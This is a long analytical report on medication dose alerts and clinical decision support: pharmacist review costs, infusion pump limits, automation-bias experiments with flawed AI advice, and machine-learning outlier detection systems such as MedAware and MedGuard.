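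Prescribers' experience with the drugs also seemed to matter. Those who had prescribed them most before the trial changed only 16% of prescriptions after a message, compared with 32% to 35% for the others. The experienced prescribers may have known when departing from the label was justified, or they may have been overconfident. When messages went to pharmacists instead, the rate was 19% to 23% regardless of the prescriber's experience. A hospital worried about overconfidence could therefore send experienced prescribers' cases to a pharmacist, though the trial doesn't show that their patients would do better.

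The trial also showed that failures in such a system can be hard to notice. A software upgrade in May 2024 stopped it from checking newly written prescriptions, and messages fell from about 28 a month to 9. The error lasted about seven months, partly because the monthly number had always varied and partly because the researchers received their data late. A prescriber who relied on the messages would have seen only fewer warnings, which could equally have meant safer prescribing.

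### What a second person's time costs

Pharmacists in the Michigan trial spent an average of 7.9 minutes on each message. About one message in five led to a change, so each changed prescription took about 38 minutes of pharmacists' time, not counting prescribers' time. Barnes and colleagues call this workload minimal, which it was in their trial because the software sent only a few hundred messages in 20 months.

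The two Riyadh hospitals' software produced 491,830 ordinary dose alerts in two and a half years. If a pharmacist had spent the same 7.9 minutes on each, the work would have occupied about 14 people full time. Reviewing one dose before a patient gets it may be quicker than reviewing a long-term prescription and writing to its prescriber, but even two minutes per alert would take three or four full-time pharmacists. That expense would be hard to justify while most of the alerts were false.

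If a pharmacist spends 7.9 minutes on each of the 108 alerts from the first check in the earlier table, the work takes 14 hours, or more than an hour and a half for each of the 9 wrong doses. Raising specificity to 99.5% would cut the alerts to about 14 and the time per wrong dose to about 12 minutes. Fixing a bad dose limit could therefore save more pharmacist time than hiring another pharmacist would add.

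Hospitals already pay for review on a smaller scale by having a specialist team check a list of suspicious prescriptions. Michigan's list needed a dedicated full-time pharmacist when it began in 2020 (Ha, 2024, *Assessment of population based approach to direct oral anticoagulant management*). *Leveraging technology to improve care* describes another hospital service, where the team screened 10,472 prescribing events in 14 months, or about 34 each working day, and found that 718 (6.9%) needed action. The team reviewed more than 14 events for each one it acted on, but it didn't interrupt prescribers about the rest.

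HMP Global Learning Network's *Most blood thinner dosing problems happen after initial prescription* reports a study in which reviewers contacted the prescriber about only 18% of dosing alerts. Prescribers then made a change about three-quarters of the time, so roughly 13 or 14 of every 100 alerts led to a changed prescription. The high response rate suggests that prescribers listen to a person who has already filtered out the trivial cases. It could also mean that reviewers raised only the cases where they expected the prescriber to agree, and the other 82% may have included errors they should have pursued.

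Some evidence suggests that this kind of review helps patients. HealthDay's *Early Adoption of DOAC Dashboard Reduces Off-Label Prescribing* (2024) reports that early use of a list for pharmacists to review was associated with fewer off-label doses and less bleeding. The study was observational, and clinics that adopt a safety tool early may be better run in other ways, so the tool may account for only part of the difference.

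### Soft and hard limits on infusion pumps

The last chance to correct an intravenous dose before it reaches the patient is when the nurse presses start on the infusion pump. The pump stores a library of drugs with dose limits. A soft limit works like a soft stop, so the nurse can confirm the setting and continue. At a hard limit, the nurse must enter a different setting or program the pump by hand, outside the library and without its dose limits. Some pumps also warn about a single large change to the rate of a running infusion.

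Souza, Mourad and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Drug Library Compliance and Alert Rates in Smart Infusion Pumps*, analysed more than 13 million infusions at 90 institutions from 2014 to 2020. All seven researchers work for Baxter, which makes infusion pumps. The alerts came from fixed limits, not machine-learned models.

| Alert | Number | Nurse overrode it | Counted as a "good catch" |
|---|---|---|---|
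| Hard limit | 289,650 | Not possible | 289,650 (all) |
| Soft limit | 1,256,976 | 1,176,327 (94%) | 80,647 (6%) |
| Large rate change | 2,574,738 | 2,519,136 (98%) | 55,601 (2%) |

Souza and colleagues report an override rate of 96.4%, which leaves out hard limits because nobody can override them. They count an alert as a good catch if it led to reprogramming, and report an average of one good catch for every 34.5 infusions that used the library. But they count every hard-limit alert as a good catch, and those make up 68% of the total. A hard-limit alert would therefore count whether the nurse had keyed in ten times the intended dose or the patient needed an unusually high one. The pump data don't include the patient or the drug, so there is no way to tell these cases apart.

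The 136,248 alerts that nurses could have overridden but didn't are better evidence that alerts changed nurses' minds. They make up less than 4% of the alerts of those two kinds, but that is still about one for every hundred infusions. This would be a valuable benefit if many of them caught real errors.

Most of the overrides involved rate changes, and many of these were probably deliberate. A nurse treating a patient whose blood pressure is falling may need to raise the rate of a drug sharply, and then again a few minutes later. A warning about the large change gives the nurse no new information. A hard limit could seriously harm the patient, because the nurse would have to find a doctor or reprogram the pump while the patient got worse.

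Nurses ran 542,051 infusions, or about 4%, outside the drug library. The data don't show how many of these followed a hard limit, but leaving the library is an obvious way around one, and it also removes every other dose limit. Hospitals should check what happens after a hard limit fires before counting it as a success.

One advantage of hard limits at the pump over those on the prescriber's screen is that they bring in a second person just before the drug enters the patient's body. If the pump has taken a wrong dose straight from the order, the nurse usually can't correct the order alone and has to contact the prescriber or the pharmacist. The disadvantage is that the nurse has to wait for a reply when a delay is most harmful.

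### When waiting is dangerous

Most drugs don't have to reach the patient within seconds, so a pharmacist may be able to review the order during the usual wait. In *Prospective Medication Order Review in an Emergency Department Serving a Rural Population*, Chamberlin, Sanders and colleagues (2026) examined 2,405 orders from before and after a trauma centre began requiring pharmacist review of 101 non-urgent drugs kept in its automated cabinets. The median time from order to pharmacist approval rose from 3 minutes to 4. The median time from order to administration was 24 minutes before the change and 25 after, and patients spent no longer in the department.

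Staff can bypass the pharmacist by taking a drug from the cabinet before approval. They did this in 4.55% of cases under the new rule, down from 6.98% before. If the rule had caused intolerable waits, the rate would probably have risen.

These are medians, so they give little indication of how long a patient waits when the only pharmacist is busy. Having a pharmacist in the department made a significant difference to approval times, so a hospital without one at night might have much longer waits. The study shows that review can be quick for non-urgent drugs, but it excluded urgent ones and didn't measure how many wrong doses the review caught.

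Whether it is worthwhile to hold orders depends on how urgently patients need the drugs, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose a hospital holds all 108 orders flagged by the first check until a pharmacist has reviewed them, and the pharmacist catches 8 of the 9 wrong doses. The hospital delays 108 orders to prevent 8 errors, which is worthwhile only if the average delay does less than about a thirteenth of the harm of a wrong dose. If the check had 99.5% specificity, the hospital would delay only 14 orders to prevent the same 8 errors, and the hold would be worthwhile even if the average delay did just over half as much harm as a wrong dose.

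A twenty-minute wait for an allergy tablet does almost no harm, so the hold passes the test even with the poor check. In a severe allergic reaction, a delay of a few minutes in giving adrenaline can kill the patient, so holding that order would be a mistake unless the alert was nearly always right and the pharmacist answered at once. The better protection is a standard dose that staff prepare in advance, and a clear warning, which they can dismiss immediately, when an order departs from that dose.

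Delaying an antibiotic for a serious infection by ten minutes probably won't matter, but a three-hour delay might, so the hospital needs to limit how long the order waits for a pharmacist. If no pharmacist has answered within, say, fifteen minutes, the software could also send the order to a senior doctor. Releasing the order automatically would be simpler, but whenever the pharmacy was busy, it would let through the doses that the hold was meant to stop.

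A hospital could also hold only the disputed part of a dose. If the software flags 2,000 mg for the 20 kg child, the nurse could give 100 mg immediately while the pharmacist asks about the other 1,900 mg. A child who did need more would wait only for the remainder. This would suit a painkiller that staff can top up, but not a drug that works only when given in full at once. It also wouldn't help if the recorded weight was wrong, because the software would then release the wrong amount as safe.

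## Experiments with correct and incorrect AI advice

In a simulation, researchers can plant errors and choose when the software gives bad advice, whereas a hospital can't deliberately give a doctor a dangerous recommendation to see whether the doctor follows it. Researchers also know the right answer to every simulated case. Hospital records are little help in finding wrong doses that both the software and the clinician missed, since no alert marks them. In *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, for example, pharmacists reviewed 40 written cases containing 91 prescribing errors, with and without a language model's help, and researchers compared their answers with those of an expert panel.

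### Missing alerts and false alarms

An early experiment on automation bias in prescribing used scripted alerts rather than an AI model. Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues (2017), in *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, asked 120 Australian medical students in their last two years of training to prescribe for nine invented patients. Each patient's list of medicines included one serious mistake, such as a wrong dose or a drug that clashed with another. For three patients, the software warned about the mistake. For another three, it flagged a safe drug instead of the mistake. For the remaining three, the students knew there would be no alerts.

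| Alerts | Students missed the real mistake | Students left out a safe drug |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8% | 5% |
| None | 49% | 7% |
| Wrong | 78% | 64% |

Most of the students left out the safe drug, even though they had been told in the instructions that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the built-in drug reference, which they could open from the alert.

Students also missed more dose errors when alerts were wrong, but the increase was smaller than for wrong drugs. They missed 55 dose errors without alerts and 72 with wrong alerts, while the number of wrong drugs they missed rose from 57 to 116. These are raw counts, and slightly more of the analysed cases had wrong alerts than had no alerts, so the real increase for doses was smaller than the difference between the counts.

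On these figures, students would miss fewer mistakes with imperfect software than with none, as long as it flagged more than about 41% of the mistakes. The dose-range system mentioned earlier, which detected 54.1% of dosing errors, would cut the share that students missed from 49% to about 40%. This may slightly understate the benefit, because in the experiment every missing alert came with a false alert about another drug. The false alert may have convinced students that the software had checked the whole list.

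The reasons students typed when overriding an alert were more informative than those in the Riyadh records. Students who overrode a false alert often cited the drug reference, while those who overrode a correct alert tended to write something like "patient usual dose". These reasons would give a pharmacist some idea of which orders to question.

Lyell and colleagues also interrupted students with a dose calculation partway through some cases, but the interruptions made no clear difference. The half-finished order stayed on the screen, so it was easy to resume. Only 5.8% of the students had previous training in electronic prescribing, and experienced doctors might have caught more of the mistakes.

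Experience only partly protects against incorrect AI advice. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% among very experienced ones.

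### Pharmacists checking pills with and without AI

Showing clinicians the AI's uncertainty might help them recognise bad advice. Lester, Rowell and colleagues (2025) tested this with 30 American pharmacists in *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists' Reaction Time and Decision-Making*. Each pharmacist compared a photograph of the pills in a bottle with a reference photograph to check that they were the right pills, then accepted or rejected them. They did this 100 times with AI help and 100 times without, in random order. The task did not require them to judge whether the dose suited the patient.

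Half the pharmacists saw only ticks showing whether the pill's colour, shape, markings and score line matched. The other half also saw a chart of how probable the AI considered each possible identification. The AI normally identified 98.46% of pills correctly, which would have produced only one or two mistakes in 100 bottles, so the researchers selected images of which it identified 79% correctly. Its advice to accept or reject was right slightly more often, at 82%, because it still rejected some wrong pills that it had misidentified.

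| Situation | Cases per 100 | Correct without AI | Correct with ticks only | Correct with uncertainty shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right pill, AI accepts | 60 | 94.6% | 99.2% | 94.1% |
| Right pill, AI rejects | 16 | 94.6% | 81.2% | 86.2% |
| Wrong pill, AI rejects | 22 | 81.2% | 91.8% | 96.1% |
| Wrong pill, AI accepts | 2 | 81.2% | 76.7% | 83.3% |

Lester and colleagues conclude that showing the AI's uncertainty protects pharmacists against bad advice to accept the wrong pill. But each pharmacist received such advice only twice, or 30 times in each group, so the accuracy rates of 83.3% and 76.7% differ by only two correct decisions (25 versus 23). There is stronger evidence that false alarms made pharmacists less accurate than they were without AI advice, whichever display they used.

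Pharmacists who saw the uncertainty chart were also faster than those who saw only ticks. They took an average of 5.4 seconds when the AI correctly rejected a wrong pill, compared with 6.3 seconds with ticks. When the AI wrongly rejected the right pill, the averages were 7.6 and 9.3 seconds. In the other two situations, average times ranged from 4.8 to 5.8 seconds with the chart and from 5.1 to 7.7 seconds with ticks. Pharmacists were faster with the chart than when working alone, except when the AI rejected the right pill, but they were never faster with ticks. Different people used the two displays, and the group that saw the chart was about seven years younger on average, which could explain some of the difference in speed.

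Across all 100 cases, pharmacists were right 91.3% of the time without AI, 93.1% when the AI display included an uncertainty chart, and 94.2% when it showed only ticks. Accuracy was higher with only ticks because most bottles held the right pills, and pharmacists who saw the chart rejected more of those correctly filled bottles.

The balance would be different in a real pharmacy, where wrong pills are much rarer. Lester and colleagues cite a dispensing error rate of 1.5%. Suppose 150 of 10,000 bottles hold the wrong pills, the AI is right 98.46% of the time, and pharmacists respond as they did in the experiment. Working alone, they would miss about 28 wrong bottles and reject about 530 correct ones. With ticks they would miss 13 and reject about 105, and with uncertainty shown they would miss 6 and reject about 590. Compared with ticks, showing uncertainty would lead to about 75 unnecessary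 second checks for each extra error caught. That may be worthwhile when a second check takes seconds, but not when it means phoning a doctor about a dose. Pharmacists would also probably trust an AI more if it was almost always right, so the real figures could be quite different.

### Flawed advice from a language model

A language model can explain a wrong answer as fluently as a right one, which makes the error harder to notice. In the summer of 2025, researchers in Pakistan ran a trial to test whether training helps. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results for 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. The doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half the doctors, the researchers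 had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

Doctors offered the flawed recommendations scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those offered sound ones, a gap of 14 percentage points after adjustment. The flawed set included three cases with sound advice. If the errors did no harm in those cases, the gap in the flawed cases was about 28 points. The doctors' first-choice diagnosis was right 76.1% of the time with the flawed set and 90.5% with the sound one. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of research for doctors.

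The trial shows that flawed advice can still mislead doctors who have taken a 20-hour course, but not whether the course helps, because every participant had taken it. The trial also had no group working without ChatGPT, so doctors given flawed advice might have done as well as doctors working alone would have.

In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) then tried to reduce the damage. They gave 72 doctors trained in AI six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which again contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each case, a red, amber or green light with a numerical rating averaged from three language models of different families. Doctors who saw these cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher, with a plausible range of 1.4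 to 13.9.

This is promising because the display requires no extra clicks. However, the trial can't separate the effect of the light from that of the general accuracy figure, and using planted errors may make the light seem more effective than it is. Other models have a fair chance of detecting a change that researchers made to a good answer. But if a model makes its own mistake, perhaps because the record has the wrong weight or a guideline is ambiguous, other models may make the same mistake and show a green light.

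### Deciding before seeing the advice

"Cognitive forcing" means designing a screen so that people have to think before they can rely on advice. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) made the idea popular among designers of AI tools with an experiment reported in *To Trust or to Think*. They showed 199 members of the public photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide first, wait for the suggestion or ask for it.

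| Type of help | Right ingredient, all meals | Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | Followed the AI when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% | |
| Advice shown immediately | 56% | 8% | 64% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% | 48% |

Forcing people to think first reduced overreliance, but on the quarter of meals where the AI was wrong, they still did much worse than people with no AI. Forcing improved accuracy on those meals but left overall accuracy almost unchanged, so it must have made people less accurate when the AI was right. The averages imply a fall from roughly 72% to 67% in those cases, because people rejected some good advice along with the bad.

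Participants also tended to trust and prefer the designs they did worst with when the AI was wrong. A hospital that chose screens by asking clinicians which they liked could therefore choose the riskier one.

Later experiments outside medicine have had mixed results. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* found that trainee teachers who made their own plan first were less likely to copy a bad recommendation. In *AI-augmented decision-making in face matching*, participants did no better overall when they had to ask for advice, or when advice appeared only after they had disagreed with the AI. Those who asked for advice were more likely to follow it, whether or not it was right, probably because they asked when they were unsure.

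The disagreement condition in that study closely resembles a dose alert, which already requires the prescriber to choose a dose first. With a preselected dose, however, the prescriber sees the software's answer before forming their own. Cognitive forcing is therefore a stronger reason to leave the dose field blank than to add another step to an alert.

Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested the order of advice with 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's diagnosis before giving their own, and the other saw it afterwards. The first group scored 85% and the second 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. Doctors using ordinary reference material scored 75%. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient, the first group scored 8.9 points higher than the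 second.

The AI in this trial was usually right. It scored about as well alone as the doctors did with its help, so deciding first had little bad advice to protect doctors from. Deciding first would probably look better with a less reliable model. Even with this AI, doctors' scores on their final decisions fell in 8% of cases after they saw its answer, and rose in about 36%.

In the trial, the doctor's answer also seems to have influenced the AI's. When the doctor answered first, the AI had access to that answer, and its supposedly independent list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48% of a sample of cases, compared with 3% when the AI went first. A language model that checks doses could have the same weakness if it is given the prescriber's 2,000 mg before it calculates the child's dose. A safer design would have the model calculate a dose from the patient's details first,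 then compare it with the order.

### Warning against a treatment or suggesting one

An alert can warn the prescriber that a dose is wrong, and it can also suggest a better one. Sokol, Fackler and Vogt's argument against ready-made conclusions, described earlier, supports giving only the warning because the prescriber must work out the right dose. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested a similar idea with 228 American critical care doctors. The doctors chose fluids and blood-pressure drugs for up to six complicated sepsis cases. Depending on their group, they saw one recommended treatment, two or three options to consider, or up to three options to avoid. A panel of five specialists had already rated every possible choice.

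The recommendations came from a real model that performed well on sepsis patients overall but poorly on complicated cases. A doctor who always followed the recommended treatment would have made the best choice only 31.8% of the time.

| Advice | Doctors made the best choice |
|---|---|
| None | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Options to consider | 47.9% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% |

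Doctors who saw a single recommendation did clearly better than those who saw options to avoid. No group differed from unaided doctors by more than chance could explain, so the result is better evidence about how to present advice than about whether to give it.

Doctors often used a poor recommendation as a starting point and chose a treatment one step away from it, such as the same fluids with a different blood-pressure drug plan. These treatments were the best choice far more often than ones further from the recommendation. One participant wrote that the AI made them think more because "I felt like someone else was watching over me". But when the AI warned against a good treatment, doctors chose it 4.1% of the time, compared with 15.5% without the warning. The warnings didn't suggest an alternative, and 23 doctors complained about this.

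This counts against the idea that vaguer advice makes doctors think harder. But the doctors took a median of 106 seconds per case and knew the cases were difficult. Someone with two seconds for an alert may accept "change to 100 mg" without adjusting the dose. Sepsis treatment also has several reasonable answers, so a choice close to poor advice can still be good. But if the software suggests 45 mg because of a wrong weight and the child needs 100 mg, settling on 60 mg is still a mistake.

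### Withholding doubtful advice

Software could also keep clinicians from following bad advice by showing nothing when its prediction is unreliable, for example because the patient is unlike those in its training data. In the face-matching study, when the advice was wrong, people who chose not to ask for it did better than those who saw it, but they did worse when it was right. Withholding advice therefore helps only if the software can detect which of its predictions are likely to be wrong.

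How the screen presents a missing prediction also matters. The students in Lyell and colleagues' experiment missed 49% of mistakes when they knew that nothing was checking their work, but 78% when they expected an alert and none came. If software withholds a doubtful prediction and shows nothing, prescribers may assume that it has checked the dose and found no problem. A short note such as "dose not checked: no recent weight" would bring the share of mistakes they miss closer to 49%.

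A rough calculation with these figures shows how selective the software has to be. Suppose it flags 60 of every 100 wrong doses. Prescribers who respond like the students would miss about 36, mostly among the 40 it doesn't flag. If the software could mark 20 of those 40 as "not checked", they would miss about 30. But if it also replaced 20 of its correct alerts with the same note, they would miss about 39, more than if it had never used the note.

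### Dose advice at a simulated bedside

In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) tested advice about actual doses. In a London simulation centre, 38 intensive care doctors examined a mannequin, read a bedside chart and talked to a nurse played by a researcher. For each of six patients with sepsis, they set an hourly dose of fluid and of noradrenaline, a drug that raises blood pressure. They then saw an AI recommendation and could change their doses. The researchers had written all the recommendations. Each doctor saw four safe ones and two unsafe ones, which involved extreme overdoses or underdoses. In a pilot described in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, other doctors agreed with 93% of the safe and unsafe labels.

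The researchers asked the doctors whether they would stop the recommendation if the software were about to carry it out automatically, which would make the AI's dose the default. The doctors would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones. They would have allowed about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations.

In about 7 of those 13 cases, the doctor asked for a senior colleague's opinion, bringing the share stopped or escalated to 92%. Doctors wanted a second opinion in 40% of cases before they saw the AI's advice and in 57% after unsafe advice, so some of these requests had little to do with the AI. Doctors with less than five years' experience asked for help more often than senior ones (70% against 28%), and the two groups stopped or escalated a similar share of unsafe recommendations. A junior doctor with easy access to a senior one may therefore be as safe as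 the senior doctor alone. In the simulation, though, doctors asked for help by answering yes to a question, without having to make a phone call or wait.

Explanations did not seem to help. Eye-tracking glasses worked for half the doctors, and these doctors looked at the AI screen more when its advice was unsafe. But they did not look more at its explanations, or look back more often at the patient's chart or monitor. They seem to have recognised that the dose was extreme without investigating why. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, an earlier study of 86 intensive care doctors, found that AI advice shifted fluid doses by an average of 90 mL an hour without an explanation and 85 mL with one.

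For one unsafe recommendation per doctor, the nurse tried up to three times, following a script, to change the doctor's mind. Only two of the 38 doctors changed their decision, both juniors whom the nurse persuaded to accept a dose they had meant to stop. A second person can therefore also talk a prescriber out of a correct decision.

### A tool that works out the dose

These experiments all concern advice that the prescriber has to judge. Another approach is to make the right dose easier to find before the prescriber makes a mistake. Researchers tested a tool called Touchdose at a large London teaching hospital trust. The prescriber enters the drug, the reason for treatment and the patient's details, and the tool calculates a dose from a standard British drug reference, using rules rather than a learned model.

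Twenty doctors and four prescribing pharmacists each wrote five orders with the tool and five with their usual resources. The patients were fictional adults and children. Prescribers made errors in 34 of 120 orders without the tool (28%) and 8 of 120 with it (7%). Doses more than 25% outside the recommended range fell from 18.3% of orders to 5%. Orders also took less time with the tool, an average of 180 seconds compared with 225, so this was a rare case in which a safer design also reduced friction.

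The researchers chose less common drugs so that prescribers couldn't rely on memory, and the tool would probably help less with drugs that people order every day. They also didn't have the tool give deliberately wrong answers, so the experiment didn't measure automation bias. Five of the eight remaining errors happened because the prescriber missed a relevant detail about the patient in the written case. Some participants worried about the weights in the hospital's real records, which one described as often badly wrong. If the tool read those weights automatically, errors in them would make its doses wrong too.

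Prescribers still had to copy the dose into the order system by hand. Several thought this was likely to cause errors, and linking the systems would remove this step. But copying requires someone to enter the number, and a dose filled in automatically would influence prescribers as any default does.

### What simulations leave out

The participants in these studies were mostly rested and had little else to do. The pharmacists finished in about an hour, the sepsis doctors took a median of 18 minutes, and the intensive care doctors had no time pressure. In contrast, the UCSF pharmacist was checking the Septra order while alerts came up on other drugs. Fatigue could make clinicians more likely to either accept or dismiss advice without reading it, so it isn't clear which way the simulated results are wrong.

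Errors were also far more common in these experiments than in practice. The AI's advice was wrong for about one bottle in five in the pharmacy experiment, and for half the cases given to some of the Pakistani doctors. People who often see mistakes have reason to stay suspicious. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people miss more failures when automation is highly accurate. If that is true of dose software, a clinician who sees one bad recommendation a month may be more likely to follow it than these experiments suggest.

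Written cases also leave out much of what a clinician knows. *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, which reports experiments on whether doctors learn from evidence that contradicts an AI, notes that in practice they could also draw on the patient's history, other illnesses and the course of the disease. A doctor who has watched a patient for three days may notice a nonsensical dose that they would miss in a written case. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised studies of language models in diagnosis use fixed text, while in a consultation the AI's suggestions arrive while the doctor is still gathering information.

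Participants might be careless in a simulation because nobody can be harmed. But they also know that researchers are watching, and the intensive care doctors wore eye-tracking cameras. Being observed probably makes people more careful than on an ordinary shift, at least for an hour.

Habit is the hardest thing for experiments to reproduce. The students in Lyell's experiment overrode only 8% of correct alerts and obeyed most of the false ones, while clinicians in Riyadh overrode almost 98% of dose alerts. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because many of the Riyadh alerts were false, but the students behaved as if they had never learned to dismiss a warning, and nine cases were too few for them to learn. An experiment with a new alert can therefore overstate how many clinicians will follow bad advice and how many will heed a correct warning after a year of false ones.

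## AI alerts in routine care

Hospitals have used medication alerts based on machine learning in routine care for several years. Since early 2025, a chain of Kenyan clinics has used a language model to check clinicians' notes and prescriptions during visits.

### How a model finds an unusual dose

Outlier detection relies on past orders rather than preset limits. *Better medicine through machine learning* (2018) explains that the model first learns how probable each event, such as a drug given at a particular dose, is for a patient with given characteristics. The model then flags any new order that is very improbable for that patient.

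Suppose a hospital has records of 10,000 orders of the invented drug for children who weigh about 20 kg. Nearly all are for 80 to 120 mg, and only five are for more than 1,000 mg, so the model estimates the chance of such a large dose at 0.05%. If the designer has set the software to flag doses with a probability below 0.1%, the 2,000 mg order triggers an alert. The designer still has to choose that threshold, but the same one applies to every drug, so each drug doesn't need its own dose limit.

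The result depends on which patients the model treats as similar. If it did not use age and weight, it would compare the child with adults who can take up to 2,500 mg, and the order would look normal. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* (2021) criticises an earlier method for using only the dose and the number of doses a day.

How often doctors order a dose does not prove that it is right or wrong. Two of the five large doses in the example, though rare, might have gone to transplant patients who needed them. If a hospital's software had offered phenytoin three times a day by default for years and many doctors had left it unchanged, a model trained on those orders would treat that schedule as normal, even if it was wrong. The default would not affect a rule taken from the drug's label.

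Another approach is to train the model on orders already marked as right or wrong. *Machine learning for medication error detection* (Hêche, Ferdowsi and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 22 studies and found that this approach has become more common since 2021. But the marks are often unreliable. One team used orders that clinicians had cancelled as mistakes, and only about 70% of those were true medication errors. Studies of outlier detection often found that more than three-quarters of alerts were right, but they did not systematically measure how many errors the software missed.

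### MedAware and the value of few alerts

MedAware, the system that Leviatan and colleagues used to count prescribing errors, was probably the first commercial product of this kind. *Detection of overdose and underdose prescriptions* summarises a 2019 study of its use. The software checked 78,017 prescriptions and produced 282 alerts (0.4%). Clinicians changed or stopped 135 of the flagged prescriptions (48%), a far higher share than with most rule-based dose alerts.

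*Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm* (2026) compares MedAware with the older rule-based software at Sheba Medical Center. The older software produced almost 100 times as many alerts, but the article reports that MedAware led to more than eight times as many prescribing changes. The eightfold figure almost certainly refers to changes per alert. If so, the older software still led to about 12 times as many changes in total. Some of those changes were probably trivial, but others may have corrected errors that MedAware didn't flag.

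The two kinds of software also look for different things. In a study at two academic medical centres in Boston, the existing software would not have produced 68.2% of MedAware's 10,668 alerts. Reviewers judged 79.7% of a sample clinically valid. An earlier review by Gordon Schiff and colleagues found that three-quarters of the alerts matched the patient's chart and three-quarters of those were clinically useful, so only about 56% were both. These alerts covered several kinds of medication error, so the figures don't measure MedAware's accuracy for doses alone.

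### Adding rules to a learned model

A hybrid system uses written rules for known dangers and a learned model for orders that the rules don't cover. *A Hybrid Rule-Based and Machine Learning–Based Clinical Decision Support System* (Jeong, Heo and colleagues, 2026) describes one built for blood thinners in South Korea. It has 44 rules about patient factors such as weight and kidney function, and 1,129 about drug interactions. The learned model combines many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the order and the patient. The researchers trained it on 75,200 orders from one hospital, including 812 that pharmacists had marked as needing a change.

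Each order goes through both parts. If it breaks a rule, the system gives it a risk of 100%. Otherwise it gets the learned model's estimate of the chance that a pharmacist will need to step in. Either part can trigger an alert, but the learned model can't cancel one triggered by a rule. This protects against a model that has learned to treat a common mistake as normal, but it also prevents the model from reducing false alarms from the rules.

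The software still has to infer some of the facts its rules use. The right dose of the newer blood thinners depends on why the patient needs them, which the order may not state. The software inferred the reason from recorded diagnoses and recent surgery, and its answer matched the pharmacists' records for 252 of 284 orders (89%). For the other 32 orders, it could have applied the dosing rule for the wrong condition.

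Jeong and colleagues tested the finished system at three hospitals by having at least two pharmacists review every blood thinner order on the chosen days.

| Hospital | Orders | Orders with an alert | Alerts that needed a pharmacist to step in |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, where the researchers built the system | 466 | 88 (18.9%) | 12 (13.6%) |
| B | 966 | 310 (32.1%) | 82 (26.5%) |
| C, first test | 417 | 117 (28.1%) | 22 (18.8%) |
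| C, second test | 31 | 7 (22.6%) | 4 (57.1%) |

The system flagged every order that needed a change, but hospital A had only 12 such orders, so the true detection rate there could be as low as 74%. Each test lasted one to five days. The main results don't show how many errors the learned model caught that the rules missed, so the rules alone might have done nearly as well.

Poor data can add to the alerts. The learned model contributed to 39% of the alerts at hospital B, compared with 26% at hospital A, probably because hospital B was missing more laboratory results. A missing result can be a useful warning that nobody is monitoring the patient, but only if the alert makes this problem clear.

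This system lists flagged orders on a screen for pharmacists, who were already reviewing every order, and gives the reason for each alert. It flags up to a third of orders, which would be intolerable if each alert interrupted a doctor. The list updates hourly, which is too slow to stop a dose that a nurse gives within minutes of the order.

### Why the acceptance rates can't be ranked

Doctors accept alerts from MedGuard, made by the Taiwanese company AESOP Technology, more often than those from MedAware, but accepting a MedGuard alert usually means adding a diagnosis to the patient's record. MedGuard flags a drug when none of the patient's recorded diagnoses explains why they need it, and it suggests diagnoses the doctor can add. It learned which drugs and diagnoses go together from 1.3 billion Taiwanese prescriptions.

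*Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2025) followed 44 doctors at a hospital in Taichung during 2023. An alert system called MedGuard flagged 2.28% of 438,558 prescriptions, and doctors accepted at least one suggestion for 56.55% of those flagged. For the blood-pressure drug amlodipine, they accepted 92 of 146 suggestions, each time by adding high blood pressure as a diagnosis. This made the patient's record more complete but did not require a change to the drug or dose.

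Accepting a suggested diagnosis takes very little effort, so a doctor in a hurry might add one that the patient doesn't have. Like a workaround for a hard stop, the wrong diagnosis could cause errors in later dose checks. Liu and colleagues counted accepted suggestions but didn't check whether the diagnoses were right.

| System | Orders with an alert | What counted as a response | Share of alerts with that response |
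|---|---|---|---|
| MedAware, 2019 | 0.4% of prescriptions | Clinician changed or stopped the prescription | 48% |
| MedGuard, 2025 | 2.28% of prescriptions | Doctor accepted a suggested diagnosis or made another adjustment | 56.55% |
| Hybrid system, 2026 | 18.9% to 32.1% of blood thinner prescriptions | Pharmacists judged that someone needed to step in | 13.6% to 57.1% |

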